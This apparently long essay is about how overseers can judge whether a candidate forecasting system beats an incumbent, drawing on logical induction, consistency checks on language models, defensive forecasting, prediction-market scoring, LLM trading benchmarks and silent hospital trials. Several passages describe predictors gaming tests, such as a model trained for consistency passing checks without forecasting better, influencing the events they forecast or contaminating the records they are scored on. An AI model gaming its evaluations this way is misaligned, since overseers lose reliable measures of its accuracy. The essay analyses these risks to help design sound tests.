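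Prices can also become accurate before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes vastly longer to run on each new input. The claim that it will output one of these numbers on input n may not be proved until long after day n. The market's price for that claim on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, because a trader who kept buying such claims at a discount would profit every time a proof arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

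The prices are also calibrated, in the sense that if the proportion of true sentences among those the market prices at about 0.8 settles, it settles at about 0.8. The proportion may never settle, because sentences can come in groups that are either all true or all false. Suppose the groups have 1, 10, 100 sentences and so on, and nobody can predict which groups are true. The right price is 0.5 throughout, but just after a group of a million true sentences, at least 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true.

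Garrabrant and colleagues call a market that meets the criterion a logical inductor. Such a market also comes to trust its own later prices. For any quantity from a list that a computer can generate efficiently, the gap between the market's present estimate and the estimate it expects to have later shrinks towards zero. If it assigns equal probability to next month's estimate being 0.4 or 0.8, its estimate now should be close to 0.6. Demski and colleagues hope to use this property in their work on trust between successive agents. However, the theorem covers only later prices in the same market. To trust a candidate of a different design, an incumbent of this kind would have to learn from the candidate's record, as Hardy did from Ramanujan's.

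### A sentence about its own price

Some sentences refer to the market itself. For each day n, let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 0.80". If the price is below 0.80, χ is true and traders should buy; otherwise, χ is false and they should sell. In terms of performative forecasts, the response function drops from 1 to 0 at 0.80, so no price is accurate.

A trader who could switch from buying to selling at exactly 0.80 would profit at any price. The continuity rule excludes such a trader, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price then approaches 0.80 as n grows. It gets so close to 0.80 that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on, and the proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80 per cent.

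A predictor that gives 0.79 every day gets a better Brier score than the logical inductor. Its forecast makes the sentence true every day, so its average loss is about 0.044. If the logical inductor's price is just below 0.80 on 80 per cent of days and at or just above it on the rest, its average loss is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. But a bettor who buys at 0.79 gains 0.21 every day without risk, so the constant predictor fails the betting test despite its better score.

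### No verdict on a finite record

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently, and its good properties hold only in the limit or after an unspecified and possibly very long time. Changing the prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether the market meets the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in that time.

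This makes the criterion useless for choosing between two predictors with finite records. Even if the candidate made a thousand absurd forecasts and the incumbent made a thousand excellent ones, either record could be the first thousand days of a logical inductor. Overseers need a finite quantity to compare. It could be how much a particular bettor earns on the record, which is the idea behind the betting certificate, or how much a bettor could be certain of earning before any outcome is known.

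### Consistency checks

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure the second of these. They ask a language model several logically related questions separately, and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the answers. The bettor trades under a standard mechanism for prediction markets, in which moving the price of an event from p to r earns her log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't.

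If one of the two parties is certain to win, the bettor can profit from the forecaster who gives each a 60 per cent chance by moving both prices to 0.50. She loses 0.182 on the winning party and gains 0.223 on the losing one, for a profit of 0.041 whoever wins. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 would guarantee her only 0.010, the threshold Paleka and colleagues chose for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they guarantee her 0.057 because the mechanism penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

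The ten kinds of check include comparing a question with its negation, comparing a question with a reworded version, and applying the rule that the recession example broke. Paleka and colleagues ran the checks on several models from 2024, using 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 generated from news articles, all with known outcomes. They left out any forecaster whose Brier loss was above 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with Brier loss across forecasters.

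| Measure | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Question and a reworded version | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The correlations for all ten checks are only a little higher than those for the general knowledge test, so much of the relationship may be due to better models doing better at everything. The check on conditional probabilities looks more useful, but the best of ten checks tried on a small group of forecasters will look better than it is. Paleka and colleagues warn that later models may not show the same pattern.

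They also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini related questions, calculated the prices to which a bettor would move the answers, and used those prices as the new forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks the program used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

The bettor's certain profit is exactly the improvement in the total logarithmic score over the related questions, but the score on the question that someone actually asked can get worse. In the election example, the correction lowers the forecast for the winning party from 0.60 to 0.50. A forecaster can also be consistent without being informed. One that gives every question a probability of 0.5 passes the checks on negation and rewording perfectly. Paleka and colleagues therefore warn that a model trained for consistency might learn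 to pass the checks without getting any better at forecasting.

The checks suit a licensing decision because they can be run without waiting for outcomes and have no answers to leak. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks on questions that will not be settled until 2028. A candidate that fails many of them has a real fault, but passing is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Defensive forecasting

Bettors who can wait for outcomes are harder to satisfy, but a forecaster can sometimes satisfy them without knowing anything about the subject. In Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, a law of probability is a statement about a game between a forecaster and a sceptic. *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function* explains that the sceptic typically has a betting strategy that makes him very rich if the law fails, with no risk of bankruptcy. If rain fell on only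 half of the days forecast to have a 70 per cent chance of rain, for example, he could get rich by betting against rain on those days.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive forecasting*, turned this around and let the forecaster use the sceptic's strategy to choose her forecasts. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with the general result. If the sceptic announces how he will bet at each possible forecast, and his bets vary continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can stop his capital from ever increasing, whatever happens. (According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), Leonid Levin had essentially introduced the method earlier.)

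She uses the method that sets prices for a single trader in logical induction. She looks for a forecast at which the sceptic places no bet. If there isn't one, she chooses 0 or 1, where his bet can't win. She needs to know the sceptic's strategy but nothing about the weather. The method works even if the outcome depends on her forecast, because her choice protects her against both possible outcomes.

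Perdomo and Recht (2025) show in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that a method can pass a test without forecasting well. For the weak test described earlier, which requires only that the average forecast match the frequency of rain, their method reduces to forecasting 0 on the first day and then repeating the previous day's weather, with 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, every forecast is completely wrong, with a Brier loss of 1, but the averages still match.

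In another of their examples, a forecaster must name a temperature each day so that the actual temperature stays below it 90 per cent of the time. She can do this without using any data, by naming an impossibly high temperature on nine days out of ten and an impossibly low one on the tenth.

The method is much more useful against well-informed opponents. For N experts and T events, Perdomo and Recht give a version whose average Brier loss is at most log(N)/(2T) above that of the best expert, whatever the outcomes. If the two experts are an incumbent and a candidate, their combined forecasts over 100 events would have an average loss at most 0.0035 above that of the better predictor. Overseers who can run both may therefore not have to choose between them. Like a paired comparison, the guarantee compares the predictors only on the events that followed the combined forecasts. If both predictors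 are poor, the combination may be poor too.

### The choice of bettors

How much we learn from a predictor being hard to bet against therefore depends on what the bettors know. Suppose the earlier barometer, which is right 80 per cent of the time, reads high on a random half of all days.

| Bettor | Forecasts that survive | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Buys, or sells, one ticket every day | The previous day's weather | 0.50 |
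| Bets differently at different forecasts | 0.5 every day | 0.25 |
| Also sees the barometer | 0.8 or 0.2, following the barometer | 0.16 |
| Has seen the day's weather in advance | 1 or 0, always correct | 0 |

The first two bettors would pass forecasters who know nothing about the day's weather. The last would reject even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities, so leaked answers can corrupt this test as well. The third is the most useful, and in a licensing decision the incumbent can often be that bettor. If the incumbent uses the barometer and the candidate always gives 0.5, a bettor who follows the incumbent gains 0.30 per ticket on average. A candidate that withstands the incumbent's bets has shown that it has at least roughly the same information about these events as the incumbent. To show that it has more, it would have to profit by betting at the incumbent's prices.

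Betting also differs from scoring in how it treats a forecast's influence on the outcome. The table uses two earlier examples of performative forecasts, the bank run and the linear response. It assumes the bettor knows the response function and bets after the forecast is public.

| Example | Forecast | True probability | Expected Brier loss | Bettor's expected profit per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
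| Bank run | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Bank run | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Bank run | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Bank run | 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Linear | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Linear | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.207 | 0.053 |

In both examples, a bettor can exploit the forecast with the best Brier loss. Like a score based on the divergence alone, the betting test doesn't reward a predictor for making events more predictable, but it also doesn't distinguish between the three accurate forecasts of a bank run.

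## Market earnings as the criterion

If a candidate can profit by betting at the incumbent's prices, it either has knowledge the incumbent lacks or can affect the outcome. Overseers could base a licensing rule on this by letting the predictors bet and giving each one influence over the final forecast in proportion to its wealth.

### Paying for improvements

The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which earnings measure accuracy exactly. The market always displays one forecast, which any trader can change from p to p′. Once the outcome y is known, the trader receives S(p′, y) − S(p, y), the new forecast's score minus the old one's, or pays the difference if it is negative. She can't control the second term, so if the scoring rule is strictly proper and she can't affect the event, she does best by changing the forecast to her own belief. If p is the incumbent's forecast, a candidate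 earns its improvement in score over the incumbent, the same quantity used in a paired comparison.

Suppose the incumbent gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the candidate changes this to 0.8. Under the logarithmic version, which the consistency checks used, the candidate earns ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.288 if the event happens and loses ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.693 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.8, the candidate earns 0.092 on average. If the true probability is 0.7, it loses 0.007 on average, because by this rule 0.8 is slightly further from 0.7 than 0.6 is. Equivalently, the candidate pays 0.693 for 0.981 of a ticket on the event, and the price per ticket rises from 0.60 to 0.80 as it buys.

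When several predictors trade in turn, each is paid its own forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaces. The intermediate scores cancel, so the overseers pay only the last score minus the first. A group of forecasters therefore costs no more than one, as Hanson (2007) writes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. If the forecast starts at 0.5, the logarithmic rule costs at most ln 2, or 0.693, per question. A predictor earns nothing for repeating what the price already reflects. If two candidates read the same barometer, the first to trade gets the whole reward.

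### Wealth as a Bayesian weight

Hanson's rule determines how much each predictor earns, but not how much the overseers should rely on it. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market that determines both. Each bettor uses the Kelly criterion, staking the amount that maximizes the expected logarithm of her wealth. If tickets cost m and she believes the event has probability p, she stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on the event when p is above m, and (m − p)/m against it when p is below m.

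Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that these bets balance when the price equals the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Each bettor's wealth then changes by a factor of p/m if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it doesn't. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by the same factors, so a bettor's share of the wealth changes as the probability of her hypothesis would.

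In an invented example, the incumbent holds 90 per cent of the wealth and gives every event a probability of 0.6, while the candidate holds 10 per cent and gives 0.8. The price is 0.62. The candidate's share rises to 12.9 per cent if the first event happens and falls to 5.3 per cent if it doesn't. If the true probability is always 0.8, the candidate will typically hold half the wealth after about 24 events and 90 per cent after about 48.

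A threshold gives a candidate no influence until it passes and complete influence afterwards. In the market, a candidate's influence grows with the evidence and shrinks again if the candidate starts to do worse. The risk is also limited because, whatever the outcomes, the market price's total logarithmic loss exceeds any bettor's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share. In the example, trying out the candidate adds at most 0.105 to the total logarithmic loss compared with keeping the incumbent, however long the trial lasts.

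A predictor that has lost influence can be slow to regain it, though. If the candidate is right for 200 events and conditions then change to make the incumbent right, the incumbent needs about 150 more events to recover half the wealth. If bettors stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, wealth stays more evenly spread and the price depends more on recent outcomes. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors who staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the frequency of the event had settled.

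### Language models on prediction markets

Several groups have tested whether accurate forecasts earn money on real markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, which uses events from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on the outcomes of events. Each language model received the same news and market prices and gave its probabilities. The researchers calculated what each model would have earned by staking $1 on every question, choosing the side with the higher expected return according to its own forecast. They analysed 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sport, and left out forecasts made in the last three hours before an event was settled.

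| Forecaster | Brier loss | Rank | Average amount returned per $1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 1 | $0.943 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 2 | $0.864 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 3 | $0.909 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 4 | $0.883 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 5 | $0.805 | 5 |
| Market price | 0.187 | – | $0.899 | – |

All five models would have lost money, including GPT-5, which was about as accurate as the market. The best and worst models were the same by accuracy and by return, but Grok-4 fell from second to fourth. That drop may be due to chance, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 4's return ran from about $0.81 to $1.01.

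In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. One version of Grok peaked at 15.5 per cent ahead after less than four weeks but finished 20 per cent down, so overseers who had allocated influence by earnings at that peak would have rewarded luck. Five of the models also traded for four weeks on Polymarket, another prediction market, where none lost more than 2.7 per cent. The same Grok model won 71 per cent of its settled bets there and lost 1.85 per cent of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5 per cent of its bets and nearly broke even. A model's win rate doesn't show how accurately it forecasts, because a fairly priced bet with a 5 per cent chance of winning should lose 19 times out of 20.

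### Why earnings and accuracy differ

The size of the stakes is part of the explanation. In the invented example below, a forecaster is more accurate than the market on average but loses money by staking $1 on every event.

| Event | Price | Forecast | True probability | Brier lead over the price | Expected profit, staking $1 | Expected profit, buying 2(p − q) tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
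| Close race | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.0100 | $0.20 | $0.0200 |
| Long shot | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.0008 | −$0.50 | −$0.0004 |
| Average | | | | 0.0046 | −$0.15 | $0.0098 |

One dollar buys 50 tickets on the long shot, so a small error there loses the forecaster more money than she gains on the close race. The last column shows a strategy from *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* by Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Kalshi. If the price is q and the forecast is p, the forecaster buys 2(p − q) tickets, or bets against the event if that number is negative. When she can buy at a fixed price without fees, her expected profit is her Brier lead plus (p − q)². A forecaster who is more accurate than the price will therefore make money on average.

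The second term also rewards some forecasters who are less accurate than the price. In an example from the paper, the price is 0.5, the forecast is 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6. The forecast is further from the truth than the price, but the forecaster is right that the price is too low, so her expected gain is 0.08. Under the Brier version of Hanson's rule, the price would rise as she bought, costing her the extra 0.16 and leaving her with an expected loss of 0.08. Overseers who want earnings to measure accuracy should therefore use Hanson's rule rather than let candidates bet at the incumbent's fixed prices.

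Kelly betting favours forecasters with better logarithmic scores, and the logarithmic score can rank forecasters differently from the Brier score. Gu and colleagues give an example with three outcomes in which a forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market but loses 28 per cent of her wealth on average by Kelly betting. Her expected logarithmic loss is 2.73, compared with the market's 2.09. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) gives preliminary evidence from replayed markets, where a single forecaster's results changed materially when only the choice and size of the bets changed.

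Trading costs also limit what an accurate forecaster can earn. Zhang and colleagues report that the gap between buying and selling prices is often 2 to 5 cents. A trader who correctly believes a ticket is worth 0.52 gains nothing if the cheapest one costs 0.52. *Foresight Arena* (2026) estimates that even a good forecaster's Brier lead over prices in busy markets is only about 0.01 to 0.03, because those prices are already well calibrated.

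Earnings also depend on how well the other bettors predict. A candidate could lose money on Kalshi and still predict much better than a hospital's incumbent, or make a lot of money betting against a poor incumbent without predicting well itself.

### Bettors who change the answer

A bettor can also profit by making the event happen. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) point out in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* that prediction markets can reward people for harmful actions, and their first example concerns a terrorist attack. As in a paired comparison, anyone who raises the forecast under Hanson's rule gains if the event becomes more likely. If the forecast is 0.10 and accurate, an honest trader can't expect to earn anything by changing it. But a trader who can guarantee the event could raise the forecast to 0.99, make the event happen, and earn ln(0.99/0.10),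 or 2.29, under the logarithmic rule. That is about 25 times what the honest candidate expected to earn in the earlier example.

Overseers could offer every trader a bonus for each time the harmful event does not happen, but they would have to pay all of them. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost of a mechanism that never rewards harmful actions grows in proportion to the number of traders.

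Sometimes a trader can change the outcome just by changing the forecast. In the bank-run example, suppose the newspaper will print the market's final forecast, and the forecast now stands at 0.6. A trader who moves it to 0.9 makes 0.9 accurate, and under the Brier rule she expects to earn (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, although 0.6 was accurate before she traded. If she moved it to 0.1 instead, she would expect to earn 0.25 and would save many of the banks. But if the forecast already stands at 0.1, she expects to earn 0.64 by moving it to 0.9. In a paired comparison, the newspaper's published forecast always scored better than its rivals in this example. In the market, the last trader to change the forecast can choose which forecast becomes accurate, and she expects to earn more the further she moves it.

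Bettors can also tamper with the measurements used to settle bets. In April 2026, French police began investigating possible tampering with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris, which Polymarket used to settle bets on the day's highest temperature (Allyn, 2026, *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet*). According to NDTV Profit's *Polymarket Trader Wins $37,000 After Unusual Paris Temperature Spike*, the reading on 15 April jumped to nearly 22°C after staying around 18°C for most of the day. Minutes earlier, a trader had bet that the high would not be 18°C. No nearby station recorded a similar jump, and the national weather service, Météo-France, filed a police complaint. The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike* reports that betting on the airport's temperature was more than double its usual volume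 on the two days under suspicion.

These reports date from early in the investigation and do not establish who, if anyone, tampered with the sensor. But they show that betting on an event nobody can control gives little protection against manipulation if a single instrument records the outcome. In August 2026, Kalshi announced that it would use The Weather Company's data to verify some of its weather markets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) describes weather as something humans have very little control over, but people can still interfere with the thermometers that measure it.

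### Large and small traders

Influence through the price itself is less of a problem if no trader can move the price much. In an appendix, Oesterheld and colleagues analyze a simplified market in which each trader submits one forecast and a strictly proper rule scores each trader separately. The published forecast is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by capital. In equilibrium, the bound on a trader's error is the earlier bound for a lone forecaster multiplied by her share of the capital. If every share is small enough, all the forecasts are close to a fixed point.

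The table applies this model to the linear example, where the only accurate forecast is 0.7.

| Who holds the capital | Published forecast | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor holds everything | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 |
| One holds 90%, many small ones share the rest | 0.752 | 0.710 | 0.042 |
| One holds 50%, many small ones share the rest | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.011 |
| Ten hold equal shares | 0.705 | 0.701 | 0.004 |

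Most of the protection is gone once one predictor holds 90 per cent of the wealth. Yet licensing by earnings tends to produce this situation, because it transfers wealth to the most accurate predictor. In the Kelly example, the candidate's share rose from 10 to 90 per cent in about 48 events. The Bayesian result also becomes unreliable at that point, because Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that bettors ignore their own effect on the price.

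The small predictors could partly correct the large one. When it holds 90 per cent of the wealth, it forecasts 0.757 while they correctly forecast 0.710, so they would gradually win its money in a Kelly market. But if it kept giving the same forecast, they would need roughly 400 events to reach half the wealth. Overseers could instead cap each predictor's share, counting all of one developer's models as a single predictor. But a cap would also restrict the best predictor, so the market price might no longer be nearly as accurate as that predictor.

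Even a market of small traders can settle on a bad fixed point. If the newspaper prints 0.9 and no trader can move the forecast noticeably, none can gain by forecasting anything else, and the runs continue. Oesterheld and colleagues also assume that traders affect the event only through the published forecast, but a trader with a tiny share of the capital could still tamper with a temperature sensor.

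## Tests that separate better prediction from other sources of a higher score

Market earnings, like scores, can rise for several reasons at once. To find out how much of a candidate's lead comes from better prediction, overseers have to remove the other possible causes one at a time and measure the lead that remains.

In an invented example, a chain of shops uses a predictor to forecast each week whether each shop will meet its sales target. Head office reads the forecasts and sends extra stock and staff to the shops with the best prospects. The incumbent's Brier loss is 0.200 while it is in use, and a candidate's is 0.150 when head office tries it instead. During this trial, the overseers withhold a random half of the candidate's forecasts from head office and run the incumbent on the same shops without showing head office its forecasts. They then drop the questions whose answers had reached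 the candidate through early sales figures. Finally, they replace the shops' reports with bank records, because the reporting software had been using the candidate's forecasts to fill in late results.

| Forecasts scored | Incumbent's loss | Candidate's loss | Lead | Removed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that head office saw | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 | – |
| Sealed | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.015 | 0.035 (influence) |
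| Sealed, without leaked questions | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.005 (leakage) |
| The same, checked against bank records | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.008 | 0.002 (record) |

Only 0.008 of the 0.050 could still be a gain in accuracy, and even that could be luck. Even if the candidate were perfectly accurate and always differed from the incumbent by the same amount, it would take about 380 paired forecasts for a lead of 0.008 to reach two standard errors.

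The four parts always add up to 0.050 because each step starts where the last one stopped. Treating them as the effects of four separate causes also assumes that each step would remove the same amount in any order. That assumption is nearly true of the leaks. If the candidate knew the leaked answers outright, 26 leaked questions in 1,000 would explain the 0.005, and influence could not improve its score on those questions. Dropping those questions first would raise the measured influence only from 0.035 to about 0.036.

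The assumption fails badly when either of two causes could produce the same gain alone. Suppose managers who see a forecast both act on it and copy it into the sales report, and either would be enough to make the report match the forecast. Scoring against an independent record would then leave the score unchanged, and so would stopping the managers from acting on the forecast, but doing both would remove the whole gain.

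The example uses four of the seven tests below.

| Test | Holds fixed | Exposes | Misses | Data and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate silently beside the incumbent | Events, and what people see | Easier events, practical faults | What happens once people see the candidate's forecasts | One record for both; wait for outcomes |
| Seal a random half of the forecasts | The candidate and the kind of event | Influence | Leaks; effects of one case on another | Often hundreds of outcomes in each half |
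| Write the questions after freezing both predictors | Both predictors | Leaked and reused answers | Influence | Wait until the questions settle |
| Use a record the predictors cannot touch | Forecasts and events | Help in writing the record | Influence on the events themselves | Extra measurement, perhaps of a sample |
| Replay both on the same stored history | Past observations | Easier events, later influence | Memorised answers | Computing time only |
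| Move both to new conditions | Both predictors | Gains that depend on one place or audience | Real knowledge that is only local | A new record at each site |
| Measure the value to someone with different aims | The forecasts | Predictability that does not help the user | Good forecasts that people ignore | Often months or years |

### Silent trials

Hospitals call the first test a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On patients set aside at random from the original data, it had an AUC of 0.90. When a research team ran it on new patients in 2020 without showing the results to the doctors, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

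The researchers first suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger. Adding age and the side of the affected kidney to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem was the image format, because the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting them raised the AUC to about 0.85. That figure did not come from a fully independent test, because the researchers had used the same patients to find the fault. But they then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on other patients, where its AUC was 0.91.

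In a silent trial, the candidate cannot influence the events it forecasts, but the incumbent still can. In the earlier hospital example, a candidate that forecast a risk of 0.25 would have passed a silent trial because doctors were treating the patients on the incumbent's advice. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial also cannot directly show whether a system saves pathologists time.

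Silent trials take less time than trials in which clinicians act on the forecasts. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in hospitals* found that silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months on average and small clinical trials 10.1 months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a more recent silent trial at GOSH, a London children's hospital, in which researchers predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the Toronto study, calls for silent trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

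### Sealed and randomised release

To measure influence, overseers have to show people some of the candidate's forecasts. In the shop example, the loss is 0.035 higher on sealed forecasts than on released ones. If the forecasts are accurate and similarly confident, this gap reaches two standard errors with about 350 shops in each half. The overseers should draw lots only after the candidate has given its forecast, as with the counterfactual oracle.

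The comparison assumes that a forecast affects only the case it is about, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a kind of locality. This may not hold for the shops. If head office has a fixed amount of stock, anything extra for a released shop has to come from other shops, including sealed ones. This could distort the sealed score, and an error of 0.008 would be as large as the remaining gain. Randomising whole regions would reduce the problem, but it takes more data because shops in the same region tend to do well or badly together.

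People may also respond differently in a trial. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from an existing experiment to simulate how judges respond to a model's recommendations. It concludes that their response can depend on the experimenters' choices, such as how they assign cases and how often the model recommends action. Head office might therefore rely more on the forecasts once it receives all of them. A small release can also mislead because, in the worst case, the people in the sample make the forecasts come true while the wider population makes them false (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, *Performative Learning Theory*, 2026).

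Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test for influence that does not need a trained model. Testers assign a favourable or unfavourable prediction to each case at random and compare the outcomes. If the event happens with probability a after one prediction and b after the other, the number of cases needed in each group, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

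3.84 × (a + b)(2 − a − b) / [2(a − b)²].

If shops meet their targets 55 per cent of the time after a favourable prediction and 45 per cent after an unfavourable one, the formula gives 192 shops per group. For 51 and 49 per cent, it gives about 4,800. With groups this size, the average result is only just significant, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times in five takes roughly twice as many shops.

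The researchers found no dataset made for this purpose, so they used records from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect on clicks in the men's data but not in the women's. The effect was so small, and clicks so rare, that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only 52 per cent of the time. Position on a page is not a forecast, so the result is better evidence of how hard it is to detect weak effects than of how people respond to predictions.

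This test compares averages, so it can miss influence that works in opposite directions. If a favourable prediction helps half the shops and makes the other half complacent, the two effects may cancel out. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that a negative result does not prove there is no influence. They also leave out the delay before outcomes are known.

Withholding forecasts from patients can lead to deaths, a more serious harm than the sales a company loses by withholding them from shops. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculate how many patients a health service should hold out to train its next model. Their example is a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, two methods gave best holdout sizes of 10,271 and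 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases. The data were synthetic, but the calculation suggests that a large service might need to hold out only about 3 per cent of its patients. Under the paper's assumptions, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a small hospital would have to hold out a larger share.

### Fresh questions, independent records and replay

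Sealing does not remove leaks, because a candidate that already contains the answer scores well whether or not anyone reads its forecast. Using questions about future events, written after both predictors are frozen, prevents leaks and stops the developer from tailoring the candidate to the test. For the shops, this adds only a week's delay, but a question about the next five years may take five years to resolve, by which time both predictors will probably be out of date.

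An independent record can be harder to obtain. Feng's policy for approving updates assumes the correct outcome is available for every case, but she says it is not always easy to obtain. In pathology, experts may disagree about the diagnosis. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests using a consensus of several experts, further laboratory tests or the patient's later health. Overseers who lack the resources to do this for every case can check a random sample and estimate how much the usual record favours the candidate.

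Two predictors can be compared by replaying a stored history through both, without collecting new outcomes. Schmidhuber based his compression progress theory of curiosity on this idea. A predictor that gives an observation probability P can encode it in about log₂(1/P) bits, so better predictions make the encoded history shorter. After each change to its model, an agent replays its stored history through the old and new versions, and its reward is the number of bits the new version saves.

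An agent doesn't directly gain reward by making its future more predictable, because both versions of its model are scored on the same past data. A blank screen stops giving reward once the agent can predict it, and random noise gives none because no model can compress it. Compression progress therefore avoids the simplest problems of the prediction-seeking and entropy-seeking agents described earlier. But an agent with a delusion box could program it to show an endless series of increasingly difficult patterns, and keep making progress without learning about anything outside the box.

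The new version could also save bits by memorising the history. If it stores the results of 1,000 fair coin tosses, it saves 1,000 bits of data but becomes about 1,000 bits longer. Adding the model's length to its score removes the apparent gain, but overseers can only estimate that length for a large neural network. They could instead train both designs from scratch on the history in time order, scoring each design's forecast of an outcome made before it sees that outcome. This compares the training methods rather than the two finished predictors. With either method, the history should end before anyone saw the new version's forecasts, or it will contain events that those forecasts influenced.

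### New conditions and other people's aims

If the candidate's lead depended on head office's habits, it should disappear at a company that does not act on the forecasts. But a real gain may also disappear, because the candidate may have learned something true about the chain's customers that does not apply elsewhere. Technical differences can also cause a failure, and the Toronto model failed on new patients mainly because of a file format. Keeping the lead after the move is therefore stronger evidence for the candidate than losing it is against the candidate. However, the lead could also survive because the new readers react to the forecasts in the same way as the old ones.

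The last test is whether the forecasts help someone who does not care about accuracy for its own sake. Suppose two shops each have a 0.5 chance of meeting their target. Head office sees a high forecast for one and a low forecast for the other, and moves stock until their chances are 0.9 and 0.1. The variance of each shop's outcome falls from 0.25 to 0.09, but the expected number of successful shops is still one. The owner gains nothing unless the extra predictability is useful in itself, for example because it reduces waste. By contrast, Good's theorem shows that free information that does not affect events should never leave a rational user worse off on average, whatever the user wants.

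Such a test can take years. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* describes a randomised trial in which ambulance dispatchers chose which low-priority patient to help first, and some of them saw a model's risk score. With the score, they chose the patient with the most abnormal vital signs 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent without it. After nearly four years, this difference was only borderline statistically significant. A good predictor can also fail this test because people ignore it. An earlier trial of an alert for cardiac arrests found no effect, which its researchers attributed to dispatchers not following the alerts.

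### A predictor that understands its own effects

Sealed tests can also undervalue a candidate that predicts the effects of its own forecasts. Knowing how people will respond to a public forecast is part of knowing the world. Perdomo looks for prediction rules that shape outcomes and are still valid forecasts, so he does not treat influence as a sign of error.

Suppose the politician whose supporters stay at home when she looks safe has a 0.9 chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. The incumbent model ignores its forecast's effect on turnout and predicts 0.9, while the candidate model allows for the effect of its own forecast and predicts 0.6.

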